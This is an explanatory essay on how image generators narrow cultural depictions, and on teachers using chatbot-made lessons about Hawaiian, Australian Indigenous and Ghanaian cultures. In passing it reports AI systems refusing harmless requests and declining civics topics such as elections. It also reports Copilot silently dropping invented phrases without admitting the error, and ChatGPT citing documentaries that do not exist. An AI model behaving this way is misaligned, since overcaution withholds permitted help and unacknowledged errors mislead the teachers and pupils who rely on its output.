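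A text-to-image model also needs text for each picture it trains on. Most of this is alt text, the description a website attaches to an image for people who can't see it, though many site owners write it to attract search engines. A Mende photographer posting pictures for friends has little reason to write "Mende" in the caption, because the friends already know, while a visitor has good reason to include it. The word may therefore become attached mostly to visitors' pictures, even when a collection includes plenty by locals.

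That is an inference, but captions do leave out a lot. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examined English captions for 20 everyday subjects, such as houses, roads and flags, in three large training collections. More than half of the captions named no place. Among those that did, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48%, and all of Africa for 3.8%. The study left out festivals because they differ too much between cultures to compare, so the figures for festivals could be better or worse.

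What captions mention depends heavily on their language. South America accounted for 1.8% of the places in English captions and 26.4% in Spanish ones. People also mention different things when they describe the same image in different languages, according to *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023). A collection with few captions in Mende therefore lacks some of what Mende speakers would notice, and translating English captions into Mende wouldn't add it.

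Increasingly, another model writes the caption. *Polytropos* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such descriptions preserve, using 374 museum objects. Five models described each object, an image generator made a picture from each description, and another model tried to name the culture from the picture alone. It named the recorded culture for 55% to 59% of the reconstructions and 52% of the original photographs, so the reconstructions looked slightly more typical of their cultures than the real objects did. It identified the specific object in 0.49% of the reconstructions, compared with 2.67% of the photographs.

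Both identification rates are very low, so the second comparison depends on only a few objects. The image generator may also have added some of the typicality itself. Curators' descriptions of 230 of the same objects lost the recorded culture about as often as the models' did, but 33% of the curators' texts pointed to a particular object, compared with 8% to 13% of the models'. Curators can use an object's records, whereas a model with information only about how such objects usually look tends to fill in the usual details.

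### Two filters

Developers use automatic filters to remove the rubbish from web collections. One common filter uses CLIP, which can compare images with text, to keep only pictures that match their captions closely enough. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs of pictures and captions, using the usual setting, which keeps the best-matching 30%. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 48% of those with English captions passed. By these figures, filtering raised the share of pairs with English captions from about 36% to about 57%.

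This is unsurprising, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so even an accurate caption in Mende would probably fail. Pictures hosted in non-Western countries also passed less often, but the gap shrank when Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, so much of the apparent preference for Western places is a preference for English. They also note that some groups' pictures may come from sites with more careful alt text. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any site type, which matters for pictures of a festival because stock photographers want an image that buyers will recognise at once.

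The other filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, scores images for beauty from 1 to 10. It helped to select the training pictures for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers often keep only images that score at least 6.5. Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum, and 177 scored at least 6.5. None of the museum's 6,191 images of African, Oceanian and ancient American art scored as high as 6. The researchers call this an "imperial gaze", in which Western taste sets the standard for everyone.

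The museum result is weaker evidence of an imperial gaze than it looks. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images reached 6.5 either, and 60 of the 177 images that did were Japanese woodblock prints. The filter mostly scores flat, realistic pictures higher than photographs of objects. In a separate test on web images, those with captions mentioning African communities were more likely to reach 6.5 than those with captions mentioning European ones. So the filter probably wouldn't remove every picture of the Mende festival, but it is more likely to keep an attractive portrait of a dancer than a blurred phone picture of lunch.

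The origins of the scores are better evidence for the charge of narrow taste. About 60% of the predictor's training images came from an English-language photography competition site, whose members had also rated them. The rest came in two sets, one rated by 294 AI enthusiasts and the other by 18. Christoph Schuhmann, the German teacher who founded LAION, the non-profit behind the predictor, said he had based parts of the design on his own "subjective taste". It is hard to establish how far today's commercial models depend on such filters, because developers rarely disclose their training data.

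### How the model learns what a word looks like

Developers train a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, by adding random noise to pictures and having the network predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. After many rounds of training, the model can start with pure noise and remove it step by step until it produces a picture that fits a caption. It learns to associate Mende festivals with masks because masks help it predict the pictures that come with those words, without anyone writing a rule that the festivals have masks.

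The best measurement of this link concerns gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people in a collection of web pictures. For each of some 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they compared how often women appeared in those pictures and in pictures generated from the same word. A straight-line fit to the training data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The rest must come from something other than these direct pairings of words and pictures.

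The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-white people. The same lack of data that makes a model unreliable about a small ethnic group also makes it hard to prove why. Pictures labelled "Mende" very likely shape what a model draws for "Mende", but the figure for gender does not show how strongly.

Scarce data can also lead a model to confuse one culture's objects with another's. *CultureCLIP* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) points out that CLIP, which many image models use to interpret prompts, often fails to separate things that look similar but mean different things in different cultures. A model that has seen few Mende masks may borrow from the masks of other peoples, a form of cultural erasure that an outsider wouldn't notice.

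### What happens to the request

Urman and colleagues audited three systems that use a language model to rewrite requests. Users typically cannot switch this off or see the new wording in the ordinary web interface. Besides scoring the rewritten requests, the researchers found that the models added pyramids, sphinxes and hieroglyphs to requests set in Egypt, and sombreros and cactuses to requests set in Mexico, whatever the subject.

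However, descriptions of Switzerland and Finland relied most on a few stock words. For these countries, at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow" or "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of the subjects. This is an outsider's gaze on two rich countries that people in the systems' home market generally don't regard as primitive. The treatment of Egypt is closer to a colonial gaze because the added words place a modern country in its ancient past. The audit hardly covers sub-Saharan Africa, so it provides little evidence of what a rewriter would add to a Mende festival, though masks and drums are a good guess.

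To test whether the added words change the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave two open image models that have no rewriter both the original requests and the rewritten versions from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. The rewritten requests added kangaroos and the outback to pictures of Australia, cobblestones and pubs to pictures of the United Kingdom, and marigolds and the Taj Mahal to pictures of India. For each image model, 13 to 15 such features became significantly more common and one or two became less common.

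Because the image model was the same in both conditions, the extra stereotypes must have come from the rewriting. This comparison provides the strongest causal evidence for any step of the route. Its main limits are that the full test covered only four English-speaking settings, with a smaller test for Switzerland, and that another AI model described the pictures. India was a partial exception, since the image models added bindis, dhotis and curry even without the rewriting.

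Rewriting requests can also help. *CulturalFrames* (2025) had a language model rewrite the 20 worst-scoring requests for each of ten countries, adding details that people had found missing, such as cultural objects and family members. The average score for matching the request rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. An automatic judge gave the scores, and some of the gain may be luck, since a second try at the worst cases often goes better. But adding what members of a culture find missing does seem to work differently from adding what everybody already expects.

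### Why sampling favours the typical

Image models usually sample in a way that makes the likeliest results even likelier, although they could in principle show each kind of festival in the proportions they learned. As a toy example, suppose that 70% of the pictures a model has learned for a request show masked dancers and 30% show a shared meal. If the sampler cubes each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, about 93% of the generated pictures will show masked dancers and 7% will show a shared meal.

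- Masked dancers: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343
- Shared meal: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027
- Share of masked dancers: 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.927, or about 93%

This is an illustration with invented numbers, and image models do not literally cube probabilities. Changing the starting mix changes the result a lot.

| What the model has learned | Trope's share after cubing |
|---|---|
| Trope 70%, one alternative at 30% | 93% |
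| Trope 70%, three alternatives at 10% each | 99% |
| Trope 40%, six alternatives at 10% each | 91% |
| Trope 30%, one alternative at 70% | 7% |

In the third row, most of the learned pictures do not show the trope, but it still dominates the output because the pictures without it differ from one another and each kind is rare. A varied culture with one famous ritual is in a similar position. The last row shows that the sampler would suppress a rare trope just as readily, so it is not biased against the Mende.

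Chatbots have a setting called temperature that does almost exactly this to the probability of each next word, and a temperature of one third is the same as cubing. Diffusion models use a different method, classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

guided prediction = unprompted prediction + *w* × (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction)

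If *w* is 0, the prompt has no effect, and if *w* is 1, the model follows the prompt in the ordinary way. The textbook chapter in *Generative Models* (2026) explains that above 1, the model also moves away from what it would have drawn with no prompt. The images then match the prompt more closely but vary less. A common default for Stable Diffusion is 7.5.

Guidance makes the chance of a picture roughly proportional to how common that kind of picture is overall, multiplied by the *w*th power of the probability that such a picture would have the prompt as its caption. So guidance favours pictures that are unmistakably about the prompt, while cubing simply favours common ones. Suppose that 30% of the learned festival pictures show masked dancers and 70% show a shared meal, but that a picture of masked dancers is twice as likely as a picture of a meal to have the caption "Mende festival". With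 *w* at 3, the dancers' weight is 0.3 × 2 × 2 = 1.2 and the meal's is 0.7, so the dancers' share rises from 30% to 63%. These numbers are invented too, and the formula is only approximate. But they suggest why a system might show an ordinary celebration as a costume parade, since a picture of a meal is harder to link to a particular place.

Research on guidance supports the general mechanism. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes how guidance concentrates on the dominant kinds of picture and systematically suppresses rare ones. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), the weaker kinds disappear early in the process, and the remaining pictures then become more alike. Using less guidance at the beginning and end of the process reduces this loss of variety. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion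 Models* (2026) reports that stronger guidance can also change which demographic groups appear.

Basu and colleagues found a similar narrowing when they compared Stable Diffusion 1.3 with its training data. For the same subject and country, the real pictures were on average 2.7 times as diverse as the generated ones. The model drew cars in India as old and battered, although the training pictures showed many kinds of cars. Some of the difference arises because web photographs show things in varied surroundings while the model often drew close-ups, and the model is now old. Still, a trope can dominate a model's output even when it doesn't dominate the training data.

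Finally, the user picks a picture. If a system offers four at a time and 70% of its pictures show masks, about three batches in four will contain at least one picture without them. At 93%, only about one batch in four will. A user who has never been to a Mende festival also has no particular reason to choose the picture without masks, and may well think it is a mistake.

Such choices can influence later systems, because developers train "reward models" on human preferences to predict which pictures people will like. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audited three reward models and the LAION predictor, and found that they respond to how faithful and clean an image is, not to the demographic group it shows. This is mildly reassuring about skin colour, but a scorer that treats all groups alike could still prefer pictures of masks to pictures of meals.

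### Diversity by rule

An obvious remedy for systems that narrow what they show is to instruct them to vary it. Google tried something like this in early 2024, when its Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people. Within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of Black Vikings and of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform, and Google paused the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show one. He added that Gemini had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

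The tuning had a sensible purpose. As Raghavan wrote, someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The rule failed because it treated the make-up of every group as an accident that the system could vary. That is nearly true of football players, but the racial make-up of the German army under the Nazis resulted from a policy, and changing it hides the policy.

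Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how instructions to show diverse people affect historical accuracy. They tested two such instructions on 756 records, each naming a group of participants in a historical event and the races or genders actually involved. Without either instruction, DALL-E 3 correctly included or excluded a racial group 65% of the time. With one of them, the figure fell to about 56%. When the researchers also added facts about the event from Wikipedia to the request, it rose to 69%. So telling a system to vary people where the facts allow it can produce more accurate images than giving it no rule at all. The labels came from an AI model, but human checkers found about 93% of a sample correct.

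In pictures of colonial rule, the roles people are given matter as much as their faces. Africa Is a Country reports a test in which 96 of 100 Midjourney pictures for "British slave trader" showed Black people as the traders, often posed like chief executives and wearing chains as jewellery. For "British slave owner", 81 of 100 pictures showed Black people as the owners. Midjourney's moderation allowed all of these pictures but blocked prompts that lightly hinted at nudity.

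Instead of following a diversity rule, the model may have learned to connect the word "slave" with pictures of Black people and then applied that connection to everyone in the scene, whatever the sentence meant. Either way, the pictures show the victims of the trade as its perpetrators. Wan and colleagues' method can catch such errors because it prompts for one role at a time, so a picture of slave traders has to match the people who traded slaves.

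### Would better data be enough?

Many researchers regard the outsider's view chiefly as a data problem. If models learn from lopsided collections, developers should collect more pictures from more places, with captions in more languages, and stop discarding what they already have. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) points out that developers disproportionately exclude non-English web data, though much of it is useful. *No Filter* (2024) recommends training on data in many languages, possibly followed by a short period on English, and reports that this improves cultural awareness while keeping scores on standard tests good. There is some trade-off between the two, and developers usually compete on standard tests.

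Measured links between data and output support this view. A model's gender bias largely follows the bias in its data, and Spanish captions bring in Spanish-speaking places. Targeted data can also correct particular confusions. Huang and colleagues retrained CLIP on matched examples of things that look alike but differ culturally, and its recognition of fine distinctions improved by up to 5.49%. However, they used synthetic pictures, which already reflected an image generator's version of each culture.

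The same research gives less support to simply collecting more data. In Basu and colleagues' collections, countries with more pictures had only moderately more varied ones. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety, because so many of Norway's showed mountains, scenery and bridges. Girrbach and colleagues cite earlier audits in which a collection of two billion pairs produced more bias than one of 400 million. Even excellent data would not change the rewriter or the sampler. If a model had learned from a perfectly balanced set of Mende festivals, a rewriter could still add masks to a request before the model received it.

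A deeper reply is that the archive is a product of colonial power. Digitising every surviving print of "In a Piegan Lodge" would give a model more pictures without adding any clocks. Africa Is a Country similarly argues that biased images are not just technical glitches, because the inequalities behind them began in society and have to end there. The reply is strongest for the past. Nobody can take the photographs that colonial photographers chose not to take, and the surviving work of people like Richard Throssel and Horace Poolaw is small compared with the output of outsiders. The reply is weaker for the present, since many people in Sierra Leone have phones and the missing pictures of lunch may already exist. Language, captions and filters are a large part of the obstacle to using present-day pictures, and developers could change all three.

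Critics also argue that data alone can't determine what a fair picture would be. Hong and colleagues say that a data filter always encodes an ideology of what counts as high quality, because discarding anything means judging it. One can try to avoid that judgement by matching the world, as Basu and colleagues did when they compared the pictures with real numbers of houses, hotels and cars. They found that about a third of countries had too few pictures and another third had too many. But Sierra Leone has about 0.1% of the world's people, so a collection in proportion to population would still contain very few Mende festivals. Whether to include more depends on what small peoples are owed, which can't be settled with statistics.

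A Mende festival raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The pictures could show each activity as often as it takes place, and most would then show people sitting and talking. They could instead show what Mende people photograph, or what Mende people would want a stranger to see first, and many might choose the masks. All three standards are defensible but give different results, and choosing among them is political in the sense that it settles whose priorities count. Some pictures are still worse than others, since one that represents British slave traders as Black is misleading by any of these standards.

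The evidence therefore favours the data view on why models know so little about some peoples, and the critics' view on what a model should show once it knows more. Urman and colleagues accept that the critics' point applies to their own audit. They show that rewriters reduce Finland to snow and Egypt to pharaohs, but leave it to the people who live in each country to say what a fuller picture would contain.

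## What happens when teachers use generated material about Indigenous culture?

Hawaiʻi has required its public school teachers to teach Hawaiian language and culture since 1987, so they have to decide what a fuller picture of a culture would contain. Twenty-two public schools also teach in Hawaiian, through an immersion programme called Kaiapuni. But many teachers have recently moved from the mainland, and some know little about the subject. A chatbot can help by writing a lesson in seconds, and the state encourages schools to use AI.

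In March 2025, researchers from Stanford and other universities worked with the Ulu Lāhui Foundation in Honolulu to hold four one-hour workshops with 22 educators on Oʻahu, at two public elementary schools, one of which has an immersion programme. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in each workshop the teachers discussed how they used AI and what worried them, looked at three examples of AI output, and then designed tools for checking it.

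### Snow days and basements

Of the 22 teachers, 21 had used AI, and 15 had used it for teaching, mostly through Google's Gemini or ChatGPT. Fourteen had generated lesson plans, ten had created activities at short notice, and five had prepared materials for stand-in teachers. About 40% had used it for tasks specific to Hawaiian culture, such as preparing cultural lessons or translating into Hawaiian. All 22 had volunteered for an after-school AI workshop, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Still, many American teachers use AI. Trust and Maloy, in *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*, cite a September 2025 Gallup survey in which 60% of schoolteachers said they used it in their work.

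The teachers wanted to save time, but they were also unhappy with their existing materials. Textbooks and tests from the mainland mention snow days, attics and basements, and one teacher's pupils keep asking what a basement is. Some of these tests are high-stakes, and a child confused by the word may lose marks on a question about something else. A mainland publisher has little reason to rewrite every worksheet for one small state, whereas a chatbot can do it in minutes. The fair comparison for a generated lesson is therefore with the worksheet it would replace, whose writer probably wasn't thinking of Hawaiʻi at all.

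### A puzzle, a captain and a classroom

Zhao and colleagues made their three examples with ChatGPT and Gemini, after two rounds of feedback from educators in Hawaiʻi. They didn't tell the teachers to look for cultural faults in the examples, although each workshop opened with a short talk about AI and its biases.

In one maths puzzle for fifth graders in Honolulu, Leilani picks twice as many pineapples as Kai, Malia picks four more than Leilani, and together they pick 28. Most of the teachers found the pineapples offensive because of their link to the plantations of Hawaiʻi's colonisation. (James Dole, who built up the industry from 1901, was a cousin of Sanford Dole, who led the government that replaced the Hawaiian queen.) Others said that pineapples "don't represent us at all". They wanted things from their pupils' own lives, such as *kalo* (taro), the traditional staple crop.

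The puzzle also contains an arithmetic error, which Zhao and colleagues do not mention. If Kai picks *k* pineapples, the total is *k* + 2*k* + (2*k* + 4) = 28, so Kai picked 4.8 of them. A total of 29 would give whole numbers (5, 10 and 14), but the teachers would have disliked the puzzle just as much. Replacing the pineapples with taro would be an improvement, but using taro in every problem for Hawaiian children would again reduce them to a crop. Problems could also draw on everyday activities, such as taking the bus in Honolulu.

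In another example, a pupil chatted with a simulated Captain James Cook, the British navigator who reached Hawaiʻi in 1778 and died there the next year. The simulated Cook described his exploits as feats of navigation. In a sample answer from ChatGPT, the islanders welcomed Cook at first, tensions grew, and his visit "ended tragically" with his death. The answer left out that Cook had tried to kidnap the ruling chief, Kalaniʻōpuʻu, and that his crews brought venereal disease and tuberculosis, which killed thousands of Hawaiians.

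The teachers' recorded objections are more about AI's version of history in general than about Cook. One complained of getting only the United States government's side of events and asked for the perspective of Queen Liliʻuokalani, the last Hawaiian monarch, who lost her throne in 1893. Another said AI had denied things the teachers knew had happened.

The last example was a pair of pictures. For "a modern classroom in Hawaiʻi", the generator produced a room that teachers called "old-fashioned" and compared to the 1980s. The children all looked Polynesian, although one teacher guessed that about 30% of the pupils at their school were white. The other picture misrepresented an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo strip for stamping patterns on cloth. Pupils make these strips in art lessons. Teachers in one workshop could not judge the picture because they had never heard of an *ʻohe kāpala*. In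 another workshop, a Native Hawaiian teacher said that many new arrivals from the mainland would use such a picture "without thinking twice".

### Five concerns

Half of the teachers had already come across biased output in their own work. Zhao and colleagues group the complaints, including those about the examples, into five concerns.

- Inaccuracy came up most often. A teacher who used ChatGPT to organise a year of *moʻolelo*, the traditional stories that state standards require, found that it had mixed two stories about Māui, one about finding the islands and one about catching the sun. Teachers also reported Hawaiian phrases that nobody would put in a letter, and missing *ʻokina*, the mark for a consonant that can distinguish one Hawaiian word from another.
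- Superficial depiction covers the pineapples. One teacher also found that AI knew the famous song "Aloha ʻOe" but little beyond what most outsiders know.
- The dominance of Western narratives covers the story of Cook and the missing queen.
- Lack of diversity covers the classroom without white children. Another teacher's pictures of Hawaiʻi always contained people in hula skirts, whether or not the request mentioned them.
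- The last concern is that AI shows Hawaiian culture as history and not as something people live. When one group asked for a picture of a *hukilau*, a way of fishing with a large net, they first got an old-style line drawing, and had to revise the request several times to get a contemporary scene.

The mixed-up Māui stories are factual errors, and the hula skirts reflect an outsider's gaze. The Cook answer comes closest to a colonial gaze, because it presents an attempted kidnapping by Cook as a misfortune that happened to him. The classroom is a less clear case. It seems to show a people stuck in the past, but nobody tested whether the generator would make a modern classroom in Ohio look forty years old too. The complaint about white children differs from the others because it is a request for fewer Hawaiian faces. A mostly Hawaiian class might be accurate for some immersion schools but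 not for other schools nearby.

The teachers did not all agree about the pineapple puzzle. Some in one workshop said they "don't see it being biased", which weakens any claim that the puzzle offends people in Hawaiʻi in general. Their response also supports the Native Hawaiian teacher's worry, because teachers who see nothing wrong with the puzzle might give it to a class.

The study's 22 teachers all worked in public elementary schools on one island, and no pupils, administrators or cultural practitioners took part. The researchers chose the examples in advance, so the workshops show how teachers judge such material but not how often a chatbot produces it. The AI systems date from March 2025. Of the nine researchers, two are of Native Hawaiian descent, one is a local former public school teacher, and the other six call themselves cultural outsiders. Outsiders ran the workshops and analysed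 the transcripts, although the whole team reviewed the materials and could comment on the findings. A Native Hawaiian analyst might have grouped the complaints differently, but the researchers report the disagreements and quote the teachers at length.

### Why school use is different

An adult who comes across a strange picture of Hawaiʻi online can doubt it, look it up or scroll past. The Oʻahu teachers trusted themselves to spot a harmful portrayal but didn't trust their pupils to do the same. "Whatever you read, you believe," one said of them. A lesson also has the school's authority behind it, and pupils may earn marks for repeating what it contains. Nor do pupils choose the material, as buyers of the AI-written language books now on sale do.

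Some of these pupils are Hawaiian, so the school may be teaching them an outsider's version of their own culture. In *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025), a study of educators in Hawaiian schools, one educator warned that skewed AI accounts of the islands' history could lead "a whole generation" to see their culture through a colonised lens. Stuart Hall similarly argued that a regime of representation can teach people to see themselves as the Other. The Conversation's *Generative AI in the classroom risks further threatening Indigenous inclusion in schools* cites the American scholar Rudine Sims Bishop, who wrote that children who find only distorted or laughable images of themselves in books learn how little their society values them. Education that reflects Indigenous peoples' cultures is also a matter of rights under the UN's declaration on Indigenous peoples.

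None of these studies measured what pupils came to believe. Hawaiian children have been learning from mainland books for generations, so the danger is also older than AI. But AI-generated material may be new in that it looks local. A child can tell that a question about basements comes from somewhere else, but a puzzle about Malia and Leilani seems to come from home, so the child has less reason to suspect that it reflects an outsider's idea of Hawaiʻi.

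A teacher who knows the culture can catch errors in generated material before the class sees them, but teachers who know it well have the least need of a chatbot. Australia has the same problem, because its national curriculum requires all teachers to include Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures. *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (Alterator, Maddox and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of teachers over 35 lack confidence in doing so. It therefore tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot with prompts that imitated teachers with different levels of knowledge.

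The researchers began by asking ChatGPT and Copilot for a Welcome to Country, a ceremony that only an elder of the local people may give. Anyone may give an Acknowledgement of Country, in which speakers recognise the traditional owners of the land. ChatGPT's reply called the request "wonderful" and gave guidance for an Acknowledgement, but labelled it a Welcome. Copilot's reply explained the difference correctly but included made-up phrases in an Indigenous language. When the researchers challenged the phrases, Copilot removed them without acknowledging the mistake.

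The lesson plans were no better. For a unit on Indigenous Australians in the Second World War, ChatGPT listed documentaries that did not exist and, when the researchers asked, suggested ways to find them. Another plan had pupils write as an Indigenous person of the period and "emphasise empathy", an exercise that could easily produce racist caricatures in front of Indigenous classmates. A physics plan had pupils compare Indigenous perspectives with "scientific explanations of flight", which implied that Indigenous people had no science. Alterator and colleagues point out that a web search would often have served teachers better, and that Australia already has guides to choosing good resources, written by or with Indigenous authors.

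Any teacher can check the documentaries in a minute, but only someone who knows the language can recognise the invented phrases. A teacher will see what is wrong with the physics lesson only if they have already thought about the subject. The article is a short account for general readers and does not give the number of prompts, so it shows what these two systems can do wrong but not how often they do it.

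### Lesson plans in Massachusetts and Ghana

*Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of generated lessons. In August 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for two lesson plans, one ordinary and one "highly interactive", on each of the 53 topics in the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum. They kept the prompts short because most of the ten local teachers they consulted said they would write broad requests, and only two said they would ask the chatbot to revise its answer. Gemini declined some topics, including elections. The final set had 310 plans containing 2,230 activities.

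They scored each activity on two scales. Bloom's taxonomy ranks tasks by the thinking they demand, from remembering a fact up to creating something new. By this measure 90% of the activities asked pupils only to remember, understand or apply what the teacher had given them. The other scale, by the education scholar James Banks, has four levels:

1. Pupils hear about a few heroes and holidays from other groups.
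2. The lesson adds those groups' history but leaves the main story as it was.
3. Pupils study events as those groups experienced them.
4. Pupils act on a present-day problem.

The researchers found no multicultural content to score in 94% of the activities. Nearly all the rest were at the second level, with one at the third and none at the fourth. Even where the topic was Native American influence on American government, the plans mostly added material without changing how they presented the history. Lessons on citizens' rights did not mention that Native Americans gained citizenship by law only in 1924.

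The 94% figure makes the plans look worse than they were. It counts every warm-up and homework task separately, and a lesson on the structure of state government may not call for much multicultural content. The study also has no comparison group of plans by human teachers. Trust and colleagues cite research that found similar gaps in lessons that teachers sell one another online. In *Bots and Beginners* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025), ten experienced teacher educators rated AI-written social studies plans above those of trainee teachers. But a plan can be better organised than a beginner's and still leave out Native history.

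The models of August 2024 are long out of date, but schools don't always have the newest ones. For *Generative artificial intelligence in Aotearoa New Zealand primary schools*, the New Zealand Council for Educational Research surveyed 266 primary teachers who were unusually interested in AI. According to School News, the researchers raised concerns about free tools, which are generally older and make more errors. The teachers reported inaccuracies and a poor fit with New Zealand, and only 8% said their school had a policy on teachers' use of AI.

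The best evidence that generated lessons can be localised comes from Ghana. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (Nyaaba, Nabang and colleagues, 2025), four experts in teaching maths, science, computing and the creative arts each picked a standard national lesson plan and made a matching one with a customised version of ChatGPT that asks the teacher for local languages, practices and examples before writing. The experts preferred the generated plans. The national computing lesson defined confidentiality as one of three principles of information security. The generated one explained it with mobile-money PINs, family health records and school reports, and included vocabulary in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana.

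Mobile money is a better local example than a pineapple because the pupils' families use it now and an outsider would not think of it. It also depended on a teacher who knew what to put in. The experts gave the plans their highest score, 3.6, for leaving teachers room to adapt them, and their lowest, 2.25, for cultural representation. Maths scored worst on representation, at 1.2, and zero for challenging the idea of a single national culture. The generated lessons often referred only superficially to Ghana's many languages and histories, and some translations were inaccurate.

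These results need caution. The scale is described as running from 0 to 3, but the table contains many fours, so the order of the scores means more than their size. Each expert also wrote the prompts for the plan they later judged, and two of the paper's authors had designed the planner. None of the lessons were tried with pupils.

Educators in Hawaiian schools also described results that depended on what the teacher knew. In *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, one had to force the system to use Hawaiian terms and still got phrases like "lush tropical paradise". Another got better results by asking for output from an Indigenous Hawaiian "epistemology", meaning a Hawaiian way of knowing. She found it odd that the system assumed she wanted Hawaiian words with a Western perspective. A teacher newly arrived from the mainland is unlikely to think of her prompt.

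Trust and Maloy told Education Week (2025) that teachers should form their own plan first and then ask a chatbot for, say, fifteen ways to improve it. This works when the teacher knows enough to reject most of the suggestions. When the teacher doesn't know the culture, having somebody to ask matters more than planning first.

### Simulated historical figures

The conversation with Captain Cook was an invented scenario, but schools can buy chatbots of this kind. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* describes a collection that the company built to speak as historical figures, including Anne Frank and Martin Luther King Jr. Teachers can add their own instructions and watch their pupils' conversations on a live dashboard. Zhao and colleagues cite a SchoolAI tool as a model for their Cook character.

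Teachers who use such chatbots mostly treat them as an addition to reading. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots and AI Are Pushing the Boundaries Across US Classrooms* (2025) describes a teacher, Nate Fairchild, who told his eighth graders to summarise a passage from Elie Wiesel's Holocaust memoir *Night*, then gave them a chatbot posing as Wiesel to help. He warned them that it might get weird. In Education Week (2025), a teacher called Brown uses a character chatbot for a "wax museum" project in which pupils present a historical figure, and says they still have to do the research themselves. A shy child may well ask a chatbot a question they would never ask in class.

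Critics object that the characters are evasive. Futurism quotes one as saying that the Anne Frank chatbot "violates every premise of Holocaust-education", and notes that earlier bots of this kind got basic biographical facts wrong and avoided hard questions. ChatGPT's account of Cook is similarly evasive. Developers have good reasons to make a children's chatbot gentle, but a gentle account favours whoever did the harm because it leaves the harm out.

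The simulated Cook is not faithful to the real one. Cook's journal for January 1778 records his orders to keep infected sailors away from Hawaiian women, and he later wrote that the disease had spread anyway. A pupil who read two pages of the journal would learn more about the harm than one who relied on ChatGPT's summary. A faithful simulation should still be biased, since the real Cook would also have been proud of his navigation, and a good teacher could have the class cross-examine him. But it would give only one side, so the lesson would still need Hawaiian accounts of the same events.

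Simulating a member of the community instead does not solve the problem. In *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation*, Mcmaster, Morrison and colleagues (2026) told AI tools to take on the persona of an Australian First Nations person, an instruction they call problematic. The four researchers then analysed their own reactions to the results. They found that the answers were superficial and generalised, merged the continent's many peoples into one, and gave Western narratives in place of First Nations perspectives. Four people's reflections cannot establish how common this is. But a made-up Aboriginal speaker also can't be checked against a real person's words, the way historians can check the simulated Cook against what Cook wrote.

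### Checking who taught the author

In the last part of each workshop, the Oʻahu teachers designed ways to check AI output. The idea they discussed most was a tool for tracing sources. A teacher could click on a source and see who wrote it, who the author's *kumu* (teacher) was, and who had taught that kumu.

A moʻolelo or a proverb has no single correct version, and different practitioners interpret it differently. An ordinary fact-checker compares a claim with the right answer, which doesn't help if several versions are right. The teachers wanted to know whose version they had, and whether that person had learned from somebody they trusted. As one put it, "You're always going back to who was their teacher?" In Australia, La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history* reports that AI tools often separate Indigenous knowledge from its authors and custodians.

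Building such a tool would be hard. A chatbot's sentence about Māui draws on patterns from many texts, and researchers are still working out how to attribute it to any of them. A system could more easily search for related sources and show their lineage, but this would not prove that the chatbot had used them. Many of the sources are not online, and somebody would have to record who taught whom and settle disputes about it.

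The teachers also wanted a simple display of whose perspectives an answer included and whose it left out. Software can roughly guess which views a text expresses, but it can't list every view the text omits, so a user would probably have to name a perspective and ask whether it was there. Zhao and colleagues also warn that if a tool presented the harm Cook did as the "Hawaiian perspective" and its absence as another perspective, it would turn a factual omission into a difference of opinion. Hawaiian views also vary. For example, immersion teachers had read old Hawaiian-language newspapers that called surfing bad.

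A third idea was to flag suspect output with a bright warning that children would notice. Pupils could also flag passages themselves and say what kind of bias they suspected, which would make the chatbot's mistakes part of the lesson. However, someone would still need to identify the mistakes correctly, and the teachers had disagreed about the pineapples.

Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas in a design for a browser extension. Teachers would flag a doubtful answer, see what others had reported about similar ones, and pass difficult cases to more experienced members of the community. The design exists only as drawings, so nobody knows how many errors it would catch or whether busy teachers would use it. Teachers already complained about having to "double-check" every answer, and more checking could use up the time AI was supposed to save. After checking, teachers may sensibly decide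 to write some lessons without AI, and they showed more interest in making such decisions than in improving the companies' products.

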